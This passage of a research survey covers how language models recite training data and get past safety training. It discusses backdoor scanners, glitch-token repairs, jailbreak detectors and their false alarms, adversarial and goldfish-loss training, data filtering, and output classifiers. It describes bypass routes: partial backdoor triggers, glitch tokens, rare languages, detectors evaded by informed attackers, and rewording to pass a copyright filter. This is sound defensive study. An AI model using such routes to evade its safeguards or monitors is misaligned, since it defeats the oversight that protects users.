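The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed hostile reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In 12 models with the same backdoor, outputs matched planted examples more often and more closely than they matched harmless examples from the same fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared whole texts by meaning, so these matches aren't necessarily verbatim.

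The method doesn't find every backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, found no method that reliably reveals all the backdoors.

In these models, the same training examples lead to both recitation and unsafe behavior. That is a shared cause of a kind, but it lies in the training data rather than in poor coverage of an input. The familiar chat template brings out the memorized examples, while the planted phrase brings out the unsafe behavior. Entropy also differs between the two failures, since a planted trigger makes the output more predictable, whereas Ko and colleagues found that uncertainty rose before recitation.

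Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, versions with at least three of the five tokens worked especially well, and inputs closer to the training examples set off the backdoor more reliably. Ordinary safety bypasses may behave differently because they don't depend on planted examples.

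### A combined experiment

A direct test of the three hypotheses requires a model whose pretraining data and safety data are both public. The OLMo models nearly meet this requirement, because researchers can search their pretraining text and their fine-tuning examples. Before running any prompts, researchers would score each one on how closely its token sequences match the pretraining data and on how closely it resembles the nearest refusal example. They would then choose prompts to fill all four combinations of high and low scores.

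It is hard to measure both failures with exactly the same prompt. A model that answers a harmful request has little occasion to recite an unrelated document, and a prompt that only invites it to keep writing gives it nothing to refuse. The researchers could get around this by testing one unusual feature, such as an encoding, a rare token or an uncommon language, with three kinds of content:

- **A harmful request.** A judge would count the reply as unsafe only if it also gave a useful answer.
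- **An invitation to write freely.** The researchers would search equal amounts of output from every condition for 50-token matches with the training data, and use unseen text as a control.
- **A harmless request.** The reply would show whether the model understood this kind of input at all.

Next, the researchers would run every prompt both as written and after a repair that replaces its unusual parts with well-covered tokens that have the same meaning. They would also need a dummy repair that changes about as many tokens without improving coverage. If the dummy repair worked equally well, the benefit would come from disturbing the prompt, not from better coverage.

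Finally, researchers would run the well-covered prompts on a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless text that is known to make models recite memorized training data again. This is the step that tests the hidden-behavior hypothesis, because the prompts stay familiar while the fine-tuning partly undoes the effects of post-training.

If poor coverage causes both failures, the repair should reduce both, mainly on poorly covered prompts, and the dummy repair should do much less. If post-training hides both behaviors, the fine-tuned copy should recite more and refuse less, even on familiar prompts. If the causes are separate, some of these changes should affect one failure but not the other. Mixed results are quite possible, since coverage could explain many safety bypasses but little recitation.

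### An invented result and its margin of error

Recitation is usually much rarer than unsafe answers, so its results are harder to interpret. Suppose researchers test 1,000 poorly covered prompts of each kind without the repair and 1,000 with it.

| Invented outcome | Repair off | Repair on | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Recitations | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.41 to 2.07 |

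The ratio is the rate with the repair divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect. If *a* and *b* are the two counts and *n* is the number of prompts in each arm, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*).

For unsafe answers, *s* is 0.140. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96*s*), or 1.32, gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.39. For recitations, *s* is 0.415 and the factor is 2.26, so the interval runs from 0.41 to 2.07. The second interval is wide because the recitation counts are small, so a few more or fewer recitations would change the ratio considerably.

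The repair clearly reduced unsafe answers, but the experiment can't show whether it affects recitation. The interval for recitation includes a cut of more than half, no change and a doubling, so we can't conclude that the two failures have separate causes.

The interval excludes a ratio of 0.30, so the repair probably reduced recitation less than it reduced unsafe answers. The coverage hypothesis doesn't require the two effects to be equal, and other causes may account for some of the recitations.

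A larger sample would help. If the repair really halved recitations from 1.2% to 0.6%, the researchers would need about 3,900 prompts in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 20,000 prompts in each arm and the same rates as in the example, they would count 240 recitations without the repair and 220 with it. The interval would then run from 0.76 to 1.10, so they could rule out a halving but not a cut of a fifth.

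These calculations treat the two arms as separate sets of prompts. If the researchers ran the same prompts in both, they could compare the results pair by pair, which is usually more precise. For passages they know the model has memorized, they could also compare the exact probability that the model recites each one before and after the repair, which reveals changes too small to show up in a count of recitations.

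### The three hypotheses against the evidence

The table rates the main findings from this and earlier sections. "Neutral" means a finding barely changes how likely the hypothesis is.

| Finding | Coverage | Hidden behavior | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models recite more after longer familiar openings | Against | Neutral | Neutral |
| Long runs of a two-token word are rare but don't cause divergence | Against | Neutral | Weakly for |
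| Random tokens made chat models recite more often than Wikipedia snippets did | Weakly for | Weakly for | Neutral |
| Models refuse less in languages with little training text | For, on bypasses | Weakly for | Neutral |
| ChatGPT completed 3.5% of memorized passages and the instruct model 75% | Neutral | For, on recitation | Neutral |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakens refusal of plain requests | Against | For, on bypasses | Neutral |
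| Fine-tuning on familiar novels revives recitation of other books | Against | For, on recitation | Neutral |
| Machine-written stories barely revive recitation, but machine-written instructions weaken refusal | Weakly against | Neutral | Weakly for |
| One update made an altered model unsafe but recovered few private answers | Neutral | Weakly for | Weakly for |
| Glitch tokens recur in inputs optimized for several failures | Weakly for | Neutral | Neutral |
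| Planted triggers work because the model trained on them | Weakly against | Neutral | Weakly for |

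## Repairing or filtering the input

The combined experiment needs a repair that swaps poorly covered tokens for well-covered ones. Several such repairs exist for glitch tokens, and one study has compared four of them on harmful requests. Developers can instead block suspicious-looking inputs with a filter.

### Removing tokens from the vocabulary

Troublesome tokens are hard to delete because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones. While building "include" and "including", a tokenizer may create "includ", which almost never appears on its own. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such leftovers make up 4% to 10% of the English entries in six widely used vocabularies. They appear too rarely in training for models to learn them well, but the tokenizer still uses them to build longer tokens.

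To save memory, some developers keep only the tokens that occur in a sample of their users' text. Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, found that across 22 languages this left a median of 5% of the kept tokens unreachable, because the trimming had removed a piece they depended on. Singkul's fix restores the missing pieces, which makes the tokenizer reliable again but also brings back rarely used entries. The method in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) never deletes a token that a longer one depends on, so it also leaves many rarely used entries in place.

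A better approach is to let the tokenizer use a leftover without passing it to the model. *Pruned BPE* (2026) does this when a developer builds the tokenizer, and fills the freed places in the vocabulary with more common tokens. LiteToken does it for finished models. It splits each leftover into its parts and merges them into better tokens, so that "cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s". The model needs no retraining, and Sun and colleagues report that it handles misspellings better.

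LiteToken finds leftover tokens partly by calculating *F*₁/(*F*₁ + *F*₂), where *F*₁ is how often a token remains on its own and *F*₂ is how often it merges into a longer one. A token that remains 100 times and merges 900 times scores 0.1, low enough to make it a candidate. But "SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't a step toward any longer token, so this method isn't designed to catch the best-known kind of glitch token.

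### Correcting how the model reads a token

Other repairs keep the vocabulary and change what happens inside the model. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the later layers that are active for over 99% of normal tokens, or for none of them. When the input contains a glitch token, their tool moves these neurons' activations toward their usual levels. Across five models, it repaired an average of 50% of glitch tokens, as judged by whether the model could repeat them. The correction also lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's score on the MMLU exam questions from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition exercises lowered the score much further, to 22.9%, which is slightly below chance.

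*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) instead adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the later layers. The adapter increases the number of parameters by less than 0.1%, and a gate switches it on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. It repaired 87% of glitch tokens on the repetition task, and scores on general benchmarks changed little. However, Fan and colleagues apparently tested it on the same tokens and wording they used to train it, so the 87% may partly reflect memorized answers.

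GlitchEdit changes a glitch token's embedding itself, blending it with the embeddings of nearby normal tokens. Its developers made safety a main measure of success. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, report that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. GlitchProber's developers tested their method on the repetition task and general abilities, and GlitchCleaner was tested mainly on repetition, spelling, length and general abilities.

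### Replacing the token with ordinary pieces

GlitchPatch changes neither the model nor the tokenizer. Tang and colleagues developed it after trying a simpler fix, deleting the last merge rule of every glitch token so that the tokenizer would produce shorter tokens instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens (about 8,100) but broke 9.7% of the normal tokens (about 10,300). The glitch rate, the share of the vocabulary that fails at least one of the three tests, therefore rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

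Deleting merge rules broke some normal tokens because they share merge steps with glitch tokens. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the test on it. Deleting rules further back in the merge history broke even more normal tokens and didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens.

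GlitchPatch avoids this by letting the tokenizer finish and then swapping only the glitch tokens in its output. A developer prepares a table of replacements in advance, as follows:

1. For each glitch token, the program lists the ways to spell the same bytes with normal tokens. It considers the whole vocabulary, including pieces that played no part in building the token.
2. It ranks these spellings by how often the model fails on their pieces and on neighboring pairs of pieces, with a small penalty for length. It keeps the best eight.
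3. It puts each of the eight into complete prompts. A spelling has to pass one basic test each for repeating, spelling and counting characters, and then gets a score from 12 further tests.
4. It takes the spelling with the highest score and tries it on four new tests. If the spelling fails any of them, the glitch token stays as it was.

When a user sends a prompt, the program looks up each token in the table and makes the swap. The text itself doesn't change.

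The score in step 3 weighs repairs against new errors:

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*P* − 0.02*A*/8.

Here *P* is the number of tests the original token passed, *F* the number of failures the new spelling fixes, *R* the number of passes it breaks and *A* the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the original token passed 4 of the 12 tests, and a new spelling fixes 6 failures, breaks 1 pass and adds 2 tokens. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. The program accepts only scores above 0.05, so it rejects this spelling even though the spelling fixes six times as many tests as it breaks.

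Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and lowered the average glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because the program never replaces one. To check whether repairs disturbed the surrounding words, Tang and colleagues asked three models about the words next to repaired tokens, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Building the table took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors, and a developer has to rebuild it after any further training.

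About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens can't be repaired this way, because no combination of normal tokens spells them. Repairs also didn't always work on realistic tasks. In five models, they raised accuracy on question-answering, copying and coding tasks that involved glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8%, which left about a third of the answers wrong.

The results support the coverage hypothesis less than one might expect from the 85% figure. In three models, replacing glitch tokens with the pieces they were merged from repaired only 38% to 44% of them. GlitchPatch did much better because it tried many spellings and kept one that worked. The pieces it kept may therefore differ from the rejected ones in ways other than how much training they had.

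### The safety test and its missing baseline

Tang and colleagues also tested three models with 1,000 prompts each, made by inserting randomly chosen glitch tokens into harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was unsafe, and it agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 replies. The table compares the four repairs, with repair rates averaged over ten models and unsafe rates averaged over these three.

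| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.1% | 6.1% |

The study doesn't report how often the models gave unsafe replies to the same requests without a glitch token, so we can't tell how much of the 23.4% the tokens caused. If the models gave unsafe replies to 5% of the plain requests, the tokens would have caused most of the unsafe replies, and GlitchPatch would have removed nearly all of their effect. If the plain rate were 20%, the tokens would have caused few of them, and it would be unclear why the repaired prompts were much safer than the plain requests.

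The test does show that the swap itself made replies safer, because the models always chose the most probable token and nothing else in the input changed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the unsafe rate fell from 22.1% to 4.9%. GlitchPatch fails to repair 12.5% of that model's glitch tokens. If prompts with those tokens still produced unsafe replies 22.1% of the time, they would account for 2.8 of the remaining 4.9 percentage points, and prompts with repaired tokens would account for only 2.1.

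It is less clear that the swap helped by improving coverage, because the test had no dummy repair for comparison. In the table, GlitchCleaner repaired more glitch tokens than GlitchEdit in all three models, but GlitchEdit prevented more unsafe replies. A model can evidently get better at reading a token without getting equally better at refusing a request that contains it, so the two kinds of repair should not be treated as one.

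The unsafe rates depend heavily on how researchers build the prompts. The starting unsafe rate was 96.36% in the GlitchEdit study and 23.4% in this one, although the same two researchers led both. Random selection of tokens probably explains part of the lower figure, since an attacker would choose the tokens that work best. Tang and colleagues also kept their limit of 64 tokens per reply, so the judge assessed only the beginning of an answer. The beginning is enough to recognize a refusal, but often too little to tell whether a harmful answer would have been useful.

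Tang and colleagues did not measure recitation or compare replies with training data. One of their tests has models copy a sentence word for word, but the sentence is in the prompt, so copying it doesn't require memorized text. GlitchPatch is good evidence that one repair can reduce safety bypasses through glitch tokens, but it doesn't show whether that repair would also reduce recitation.

GlitchPatch is also unlikely to stop the best-known ways of extracting training data, because its replacement table would not change repeated common words or the openings of famous novels. The patch for sink neurons does at least act on repetition.

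### Filters for repetition and surprising text

The most direct filter for repeated-word prompts counts how many times in a row a token occurs and blocks the prompt once the count passes a limit. It should count tokens rather than words, because repeating a word of two or more tokens didn't make ChatGPT diverge. It also has to check the output or recognize requests for repetition, since a user can ask the model in one short sentence to repeat a word endlessly.

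Such a ban does not block the other inputs that cause recitation or safety bypasses. It can also interfere with ordinary work on code or data, where long rows of zeros, dashes or identical entries are normal.

A perplexity filter is a broader defense that uses a language model to measure how surprising a prompt is and blocks any prompt above a threshold. It should catch strings of random tokens and many inputs found by automated searches. But a prompt that repeats one word many times passes, because the repetitions soon become predictable. Suppose a 20-token instruction averages 6 bits of surprisal per token and is followed by 480 copies of a single-token word that average 0.05 bits each. The whole prompt then averages 0.29 bits per token, for a perplexity of about 1.2, which is lower than that of almost any normal message.

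A perplexity filter would also let through fluent bypasses, such as the questions that Addepalli and colleagues generated or the opening of a novel that a model goes on to recite. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the filter would then block ordinary messages that are no more dangerous than the ones it lets through.

The same perplexity threshold also has different effects in different languages. Singkul found that the same sentences took 8.3 times as many tokens in Thai as in English with GPT-2's tokenizer, but only 1.5 times as many with Gemma's. Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens and a total surprisal of 80 bits, which gives a perplexity of 16. If the Thai version has twice the total surprisal, or 160 bits, its perplexity is about 2 over 166 GPT-2 tokens and about 36 over 31 Gemma tokens. A filter with a threshold of 30 would let the Thai sentence through with GPT-2's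 tokenizer and block it with Gemma's.

Blocking every prompt with a known glitch token would be simpler, but it would affect programmers most. Across ten models, Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in an average of 7.6% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 0.6% of those in a math benchmark. Few of these tokens do any harm there. When GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases across four benchmarks, only seven answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

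### Detectors that read hidden states

Some detectors use signals from how the model processes the text, rather than how unusual the text is. HiddenDetect, for example, checks whether a prompt moves the model's internal state toward the direction associated with refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested it against attackers who know how the detector works. On Llama 2 7B, 81% of all attempts got an unsafe answer and 78% did so undetected, so the detector caught only about 4% of the successful attempts.

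Their own detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal state at every layer of the model with the states of stored harmless prompts. An ordinary prompt stays close to the harmless ones throughout. A safety bypass tends to start near openly harmful requests and move toward harmless ones in later layers, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that models process successful bypasses much like safe inputs. MTK learns the usual paths of harmless prompts through the layers and flags prompts whose paths differ, so it needs no examples of bypasses for training.

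MTK caught 95% of bypasses in Llama 2 7B while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. It still caught 85% of bypasses in Vicuna 7B when attackers knew how it worked. Both models date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models.

MTK is designed to detect hidden harmful intent. A prompt that leads to recitation, such as the opening of a novel, contains none and can look like any other harmless prompt, so a filter on the output would have to stop the recitation. Harmful requests in rare languages may also be difficult to detect. Aziz and colleagues found that models represent these requests as less harmful than the same requests in common languages, so they may never come close enough to the harmful examples to show the usual path.

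### False alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on equal numbers of harmless prompts and bypasses. With that mix, a detector that catches 95% of bypasses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts is correct in 95% of its flags. In everyday use, nearly all prompts are harmless, so a much smaller share of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10,000 of a million ordinary prompts (1%) and correctly flags 950 of 1,000 bypass attempts. Only 8.7% of its 10,950 flags are then correct.

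| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 48.7% |

A detector this inaccurate can still be useful if flagged prompts only go to a slower, more careful check. If the system automatically refuses every flagged prompt, it refuses about ten ordinary users for every bypass the 1% detector stops.

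The average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 20,000 of the million prompts are in a less common language, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. These prompts make up 2% of the traffic but account for 4,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, while the rate for all other prompts is about 0.6%. MTK could have this problem because its harmless prompts came from Dolly, a collection of English instructions. Harmless prompts in Yoruba, or long pieces of code, may follow paths that don't appear among the Dolly prompts. To find out, developers would need to measure false alarms separately for each language and for code. They could then add harmless examples from the groups flagged too often.

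## Changing the training or checking the output

Input filters can miss harmful requests in rare languages, and the opening of a novel contains nothing harmful for them to flag. Developers can instead change what the model learns or check what it writes.

### Teaching refusal on more kinds of input

If gaps in the safety data cause bypasses, developers can fill those gaps by translating refusal examples into more languages, encoding them or splitting them into unusual tokens, and then training the model to refuse those versions too. Lin and colleagues' training on the stray space shows that this can work, but other punctuation still bypassed the model's refusals.

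Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a similar limit in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic. In preliminary experiments, the improvement from fine-tuning against successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They had more success adding variety to the training examples for a separate classifier that recognizes harmful content. They translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known bypass techniques to them, and the classifier generally caught more attacks as they used more of these transformations.

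A chat model might benefit from the same variety, but its task is harder because it has to refuse harmful requests as well as recognize them, while a classifier only has to recognize them. Aziz and colleagues found that chat models often recognize a harmful request in a rare language but don't refuse it.

Most refusal examples start with the refusal, so a model may not learn what to do once it has started to comply, as many models did after the stray space. Developers can also add examples in which the reply starts to comply, then stops and refuses. This training should depend less on the form of the input, because the model learns to recover from a bad opening whatever caused it. It would probably do little to reduce recitation unless some of the examples also broke off in the middle of a memorized text.

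### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model to handle them. It often fails to protect against attacks of a different kind. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by attacking the model's internal state instead of its input. Suppose the early layers turn an input *x* into an internal state *f*(*x*), and the later layers turn that state into an output *g*(*f*(*x*)). An adversary adds the small change δ that most increases the error *L*, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this worst case:

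min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*).

Here *y* is the correct output and ε limits the size of the change. Many different inputs may cause failures through similar internal states. If they do, training on those states could also protect against inputs nobody has thought of.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training on harmful text and memorized strings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight keywords that each triggered a nonsense string. They then trained the model on desirable examples only, while an adversary changed either the input embeddings or the activations of a hidden layer.

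Attacking the hidden layer made the model forget undesirable text at least as well as attacking the embeddings did. For the planted strings, the hidden-layer version did better with one dataset and the embedding version with the other, and some settings strengthened the model's memorization. The experiment provides little evidence about either failure in practice, because the team measured the probability the model assigned to the texts, not what it wrote, and ran no bypass attempts. The model had also learned the strings during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

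### Making text harder to memorize

Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data. Models memorize heavily duplicated text most readily, so this addresses a known cause of recitation, and it requires no extra computation when people use the model. But Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* that web collections are enormous and full of near-copies. The same news article may appear on many sites with different headlines, advertisements and footers. Deduplication also can't rule out recitation of text with only a few copies, since Carlini and colleagues could extract some such text.

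Hans and colleagues propose a change to the training itself, which they call the goldfish loss. Normally, a model learns to predict every token in a text. With the goldfish loss, it skips one token in *k*, on average:

*L* = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *Gᵢ* log *P*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens).

*Gᵢ* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

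The skipped tokens have to be the same in every copy of a passage, or the model will learn from one copy what it missed in another. The program decides whether to skip a token by computing a number from the tokens just before it (13 in the recommended setting), so it skips the same tokens in identical passages.

Hans and colleagues calculate that skipping every third token during training reduces a model's chance of reciting 256 tokens from 77% to 1%, assuming it predicts each practiced token with a probability of 0.999 and each skipped one with a probability of 0.95. Over 50 tokens, the usual standard for extraction, the same formula gives a much smaller drop, from 95% to 41%. If the model has only a 0.5 probability of guessing each skipped token, its chance of reciting all 50 is about one in 100,000. The method therefore works best on long passages and on text that is hard to predict.

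In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 articles word for word with normal training and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reported less memorization in pretraining while skipping only 2% of tokens. It scored recall from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in the same order in the output and the original, allowing gaps. After 128 exposures to each passage, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

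*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, describes the largest test. The developers put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. Both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.18 on these passages, no higher than on passages they had never seen. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these texts with different line breaks, which change the pattern of skipped tokens. Together, the copies can therefore teach the model the whole passage.

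The goldfish loss slows learning because it excludes some tokens from the loss calculation. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens has to read 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), the method also reduced memorization during fine-tuning, cutting a small Pythia model's rate from 12.2% to 4.3% with some loss of task performance. The goldfish loss doesn't hide which documents a model trained on. One membership test by Hans and colleagues still identified over 60% of the training documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others. None of this work compared models' refusals with and without the method.

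Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. It requires that, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible results,

*P*(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · *P*(result from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each example's influence on a training step and adding random noise. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 8, a value some developers use for language models, e^ε is about 2,981, so the guarantee is loose, although one example's actual influence is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows. If a text appears in *c* examples, the factor grows to e^(*c*ε), so the guarantee is weakest for duplicated text, which models are most likely to recite. The method also takes a lot of computing power and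 can make the model worse.

Training with differential privacy may also weaken refusal. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, compared a Llama 2 model trained this way (ε = 8) with its unprotected counterpart. The protected model failed to refuse harmful instructions 17% more often, in relative terms. They compared only one pair of models, so the result may not hold for others.

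Unlearning is meant to remove particular material after training. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and trains the model to be less likely to produce it. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal states on unwanted text toward a random direction and is designed to keep its other states unchanged. Both take much less computation than training a new model. In Meng and colleagues' 2025 tests, NPO raised the rate at which a small Llama model complied with harmful instructions by 35%, but lowered it by 12% in a larger Llama model and 16% in a Gemma model. RMU had little effect on two of the models and lowered the rate by 8% in the third.

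### Removing material before pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data is the one change to training that directly addresses both recitation and unsafe behavior, because a model can't recite a passage or explain a procedure it never learned. Each problem would need its own filter, since the novels and private emails that a model might recite are mostly not the texts that would teach it to do harm. The main experiments so far have tested only whether filtering removes knowledge, not whether it prevents recitation.

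O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could be misused. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, used for the last phase of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models trained on filtered text did about as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on unfiltered text.

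The removal was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back. By contrast, the protection from circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly failed under the same Wikipedia fine-tuning. The hidden-behavior hypothesis predicts this difference, because only post-training leaves the knowledge in the model to be recovered.

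In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would have needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained without medical tokens. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology, the closest related subject.

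They also compared filtering with RMU by fine-tuning both models on medical text until each caught up with an unfiltered model. The RMU model needed only a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical tokens.

Filtering could make refusal harder to teach, since a model trained without data on a subject may not recognize questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token removal lets the model refuse by distinguishing familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

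This result is some evidence against a simple form of the coverage hypothesis. Poor pretraining coverage made refusal easier to teach, as long as safety training included the subject. But poor coverage may not help with finer distinctions. The filtered models had trouble telling two branches of medicine apart, so they might struggle to refuse one kind of medical question while answering another.

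O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the answer. Filtering seems to work better for specific facts than for general tendencies. Earlier studies removed toxic text from the training data, and some of the resulting models were less resistant to attacks than unfiltered ones. A filtered model may therefore still try to comply with a harmful request, but lack the knowledge to give a useful answer.

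Removing a text from the training data should prevent recitation only if the filter catches nearly every copy. If a passage appears 900 times and the filter finds 95% of the copies, the remaining 45 could be enough for the model to memorize it. Famous books are especially difficult to filter because they are quoted in reviews, fan sites and schoolwork. A good test would filter a set of books from a model's training data and then prompt the model with their openings, using the extraction methods that worked on Llama 3.1 70B.

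### Checking the reply

An output check examines the answer, so it doesn't need to interpret a strange request. An answer that is useful to the person who asked will often be in plain language even when the request was not. Sharma and colleagues combined an input classifier with an output classifier. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and fine-tuned smaller models to tell them apart. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

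In automated tests on chemical weapons, this system blocked 95% of bypass attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. When the system stops a reply partway through, harmful content may already have appeared, but this happened in only about 1.2% of 10,000 attempts.

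Output classifiers did better than input classifiers on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques. The study suggests two reasons this comparison may overstate their advantage. The requests were new to the input classifier, but the replies may have looked much like those in the output classifier's training data. Also, techniques that confuse the model often make its replies worse, which may make them look more suspicious. The result is still a good reason to check replies, but it doesn't show that output classifiers handle unfamiliar text better.

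About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier version of the system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later versions are much more practical, but the participants didn't attack them.

The output classifiers screened for weapons content, so they were not designed to block a page of a novel or a private address. Blocking such text requires a verbatim-match filter, which compares the reply with a stored collection of text. One design uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which runs of tokens the collection contains. To add a run, a program computes several positions from it and sets the bit at each position to 1. To check a run in a reply, the program computes its positions the same way and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0,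 the run is certainly not in the collection, and if all are 1, it probably is.

With *m* bits, *n* stored runs and *j* positions per run, the chance of a false match is about (1 − e^(−*jn*/*m*))^*j*. At ten bits and seven positions per run, this is 0.8%. A table for a trillion runs would then take up 1.25 terabytes. A 1,000-token reply contains 951 runs of 50 tokens, so the filter would raise about eight false alarms per reply. Tripling the table to 3.75 terabytes and using 21 positions would reduce this to about one false alarm in 2,000 replies. A large company could manage that much storage.

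Near-copies are the bigger problem. A reply that changes one word in every 20 has unchanged runs of only about 25 tokens, so it passes a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row, although a reader would recognize the text at once. Checking for shorter runs would catch more of these replies but also block common phrases and legitimate quotations. Changes in spelling, spacing or language can defeat the filter too. Ahmed and colleagues got past Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter by adjusting settings and rewording their request.

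A provider can run both checks on the same text, but neither can replace the other, because a match filter would pass newly written instructions for a weapon and a harm classifier would pass a copied chapter. Neither check changes the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the checks.

### Repairs that interfere with each other

Developers usually test a defense only against the problem it addresses. Meng and colleagues' 2025 study compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions on several other risks. Of 166 comparisons, 77% showed a statistically significant change, mostly for the worse.

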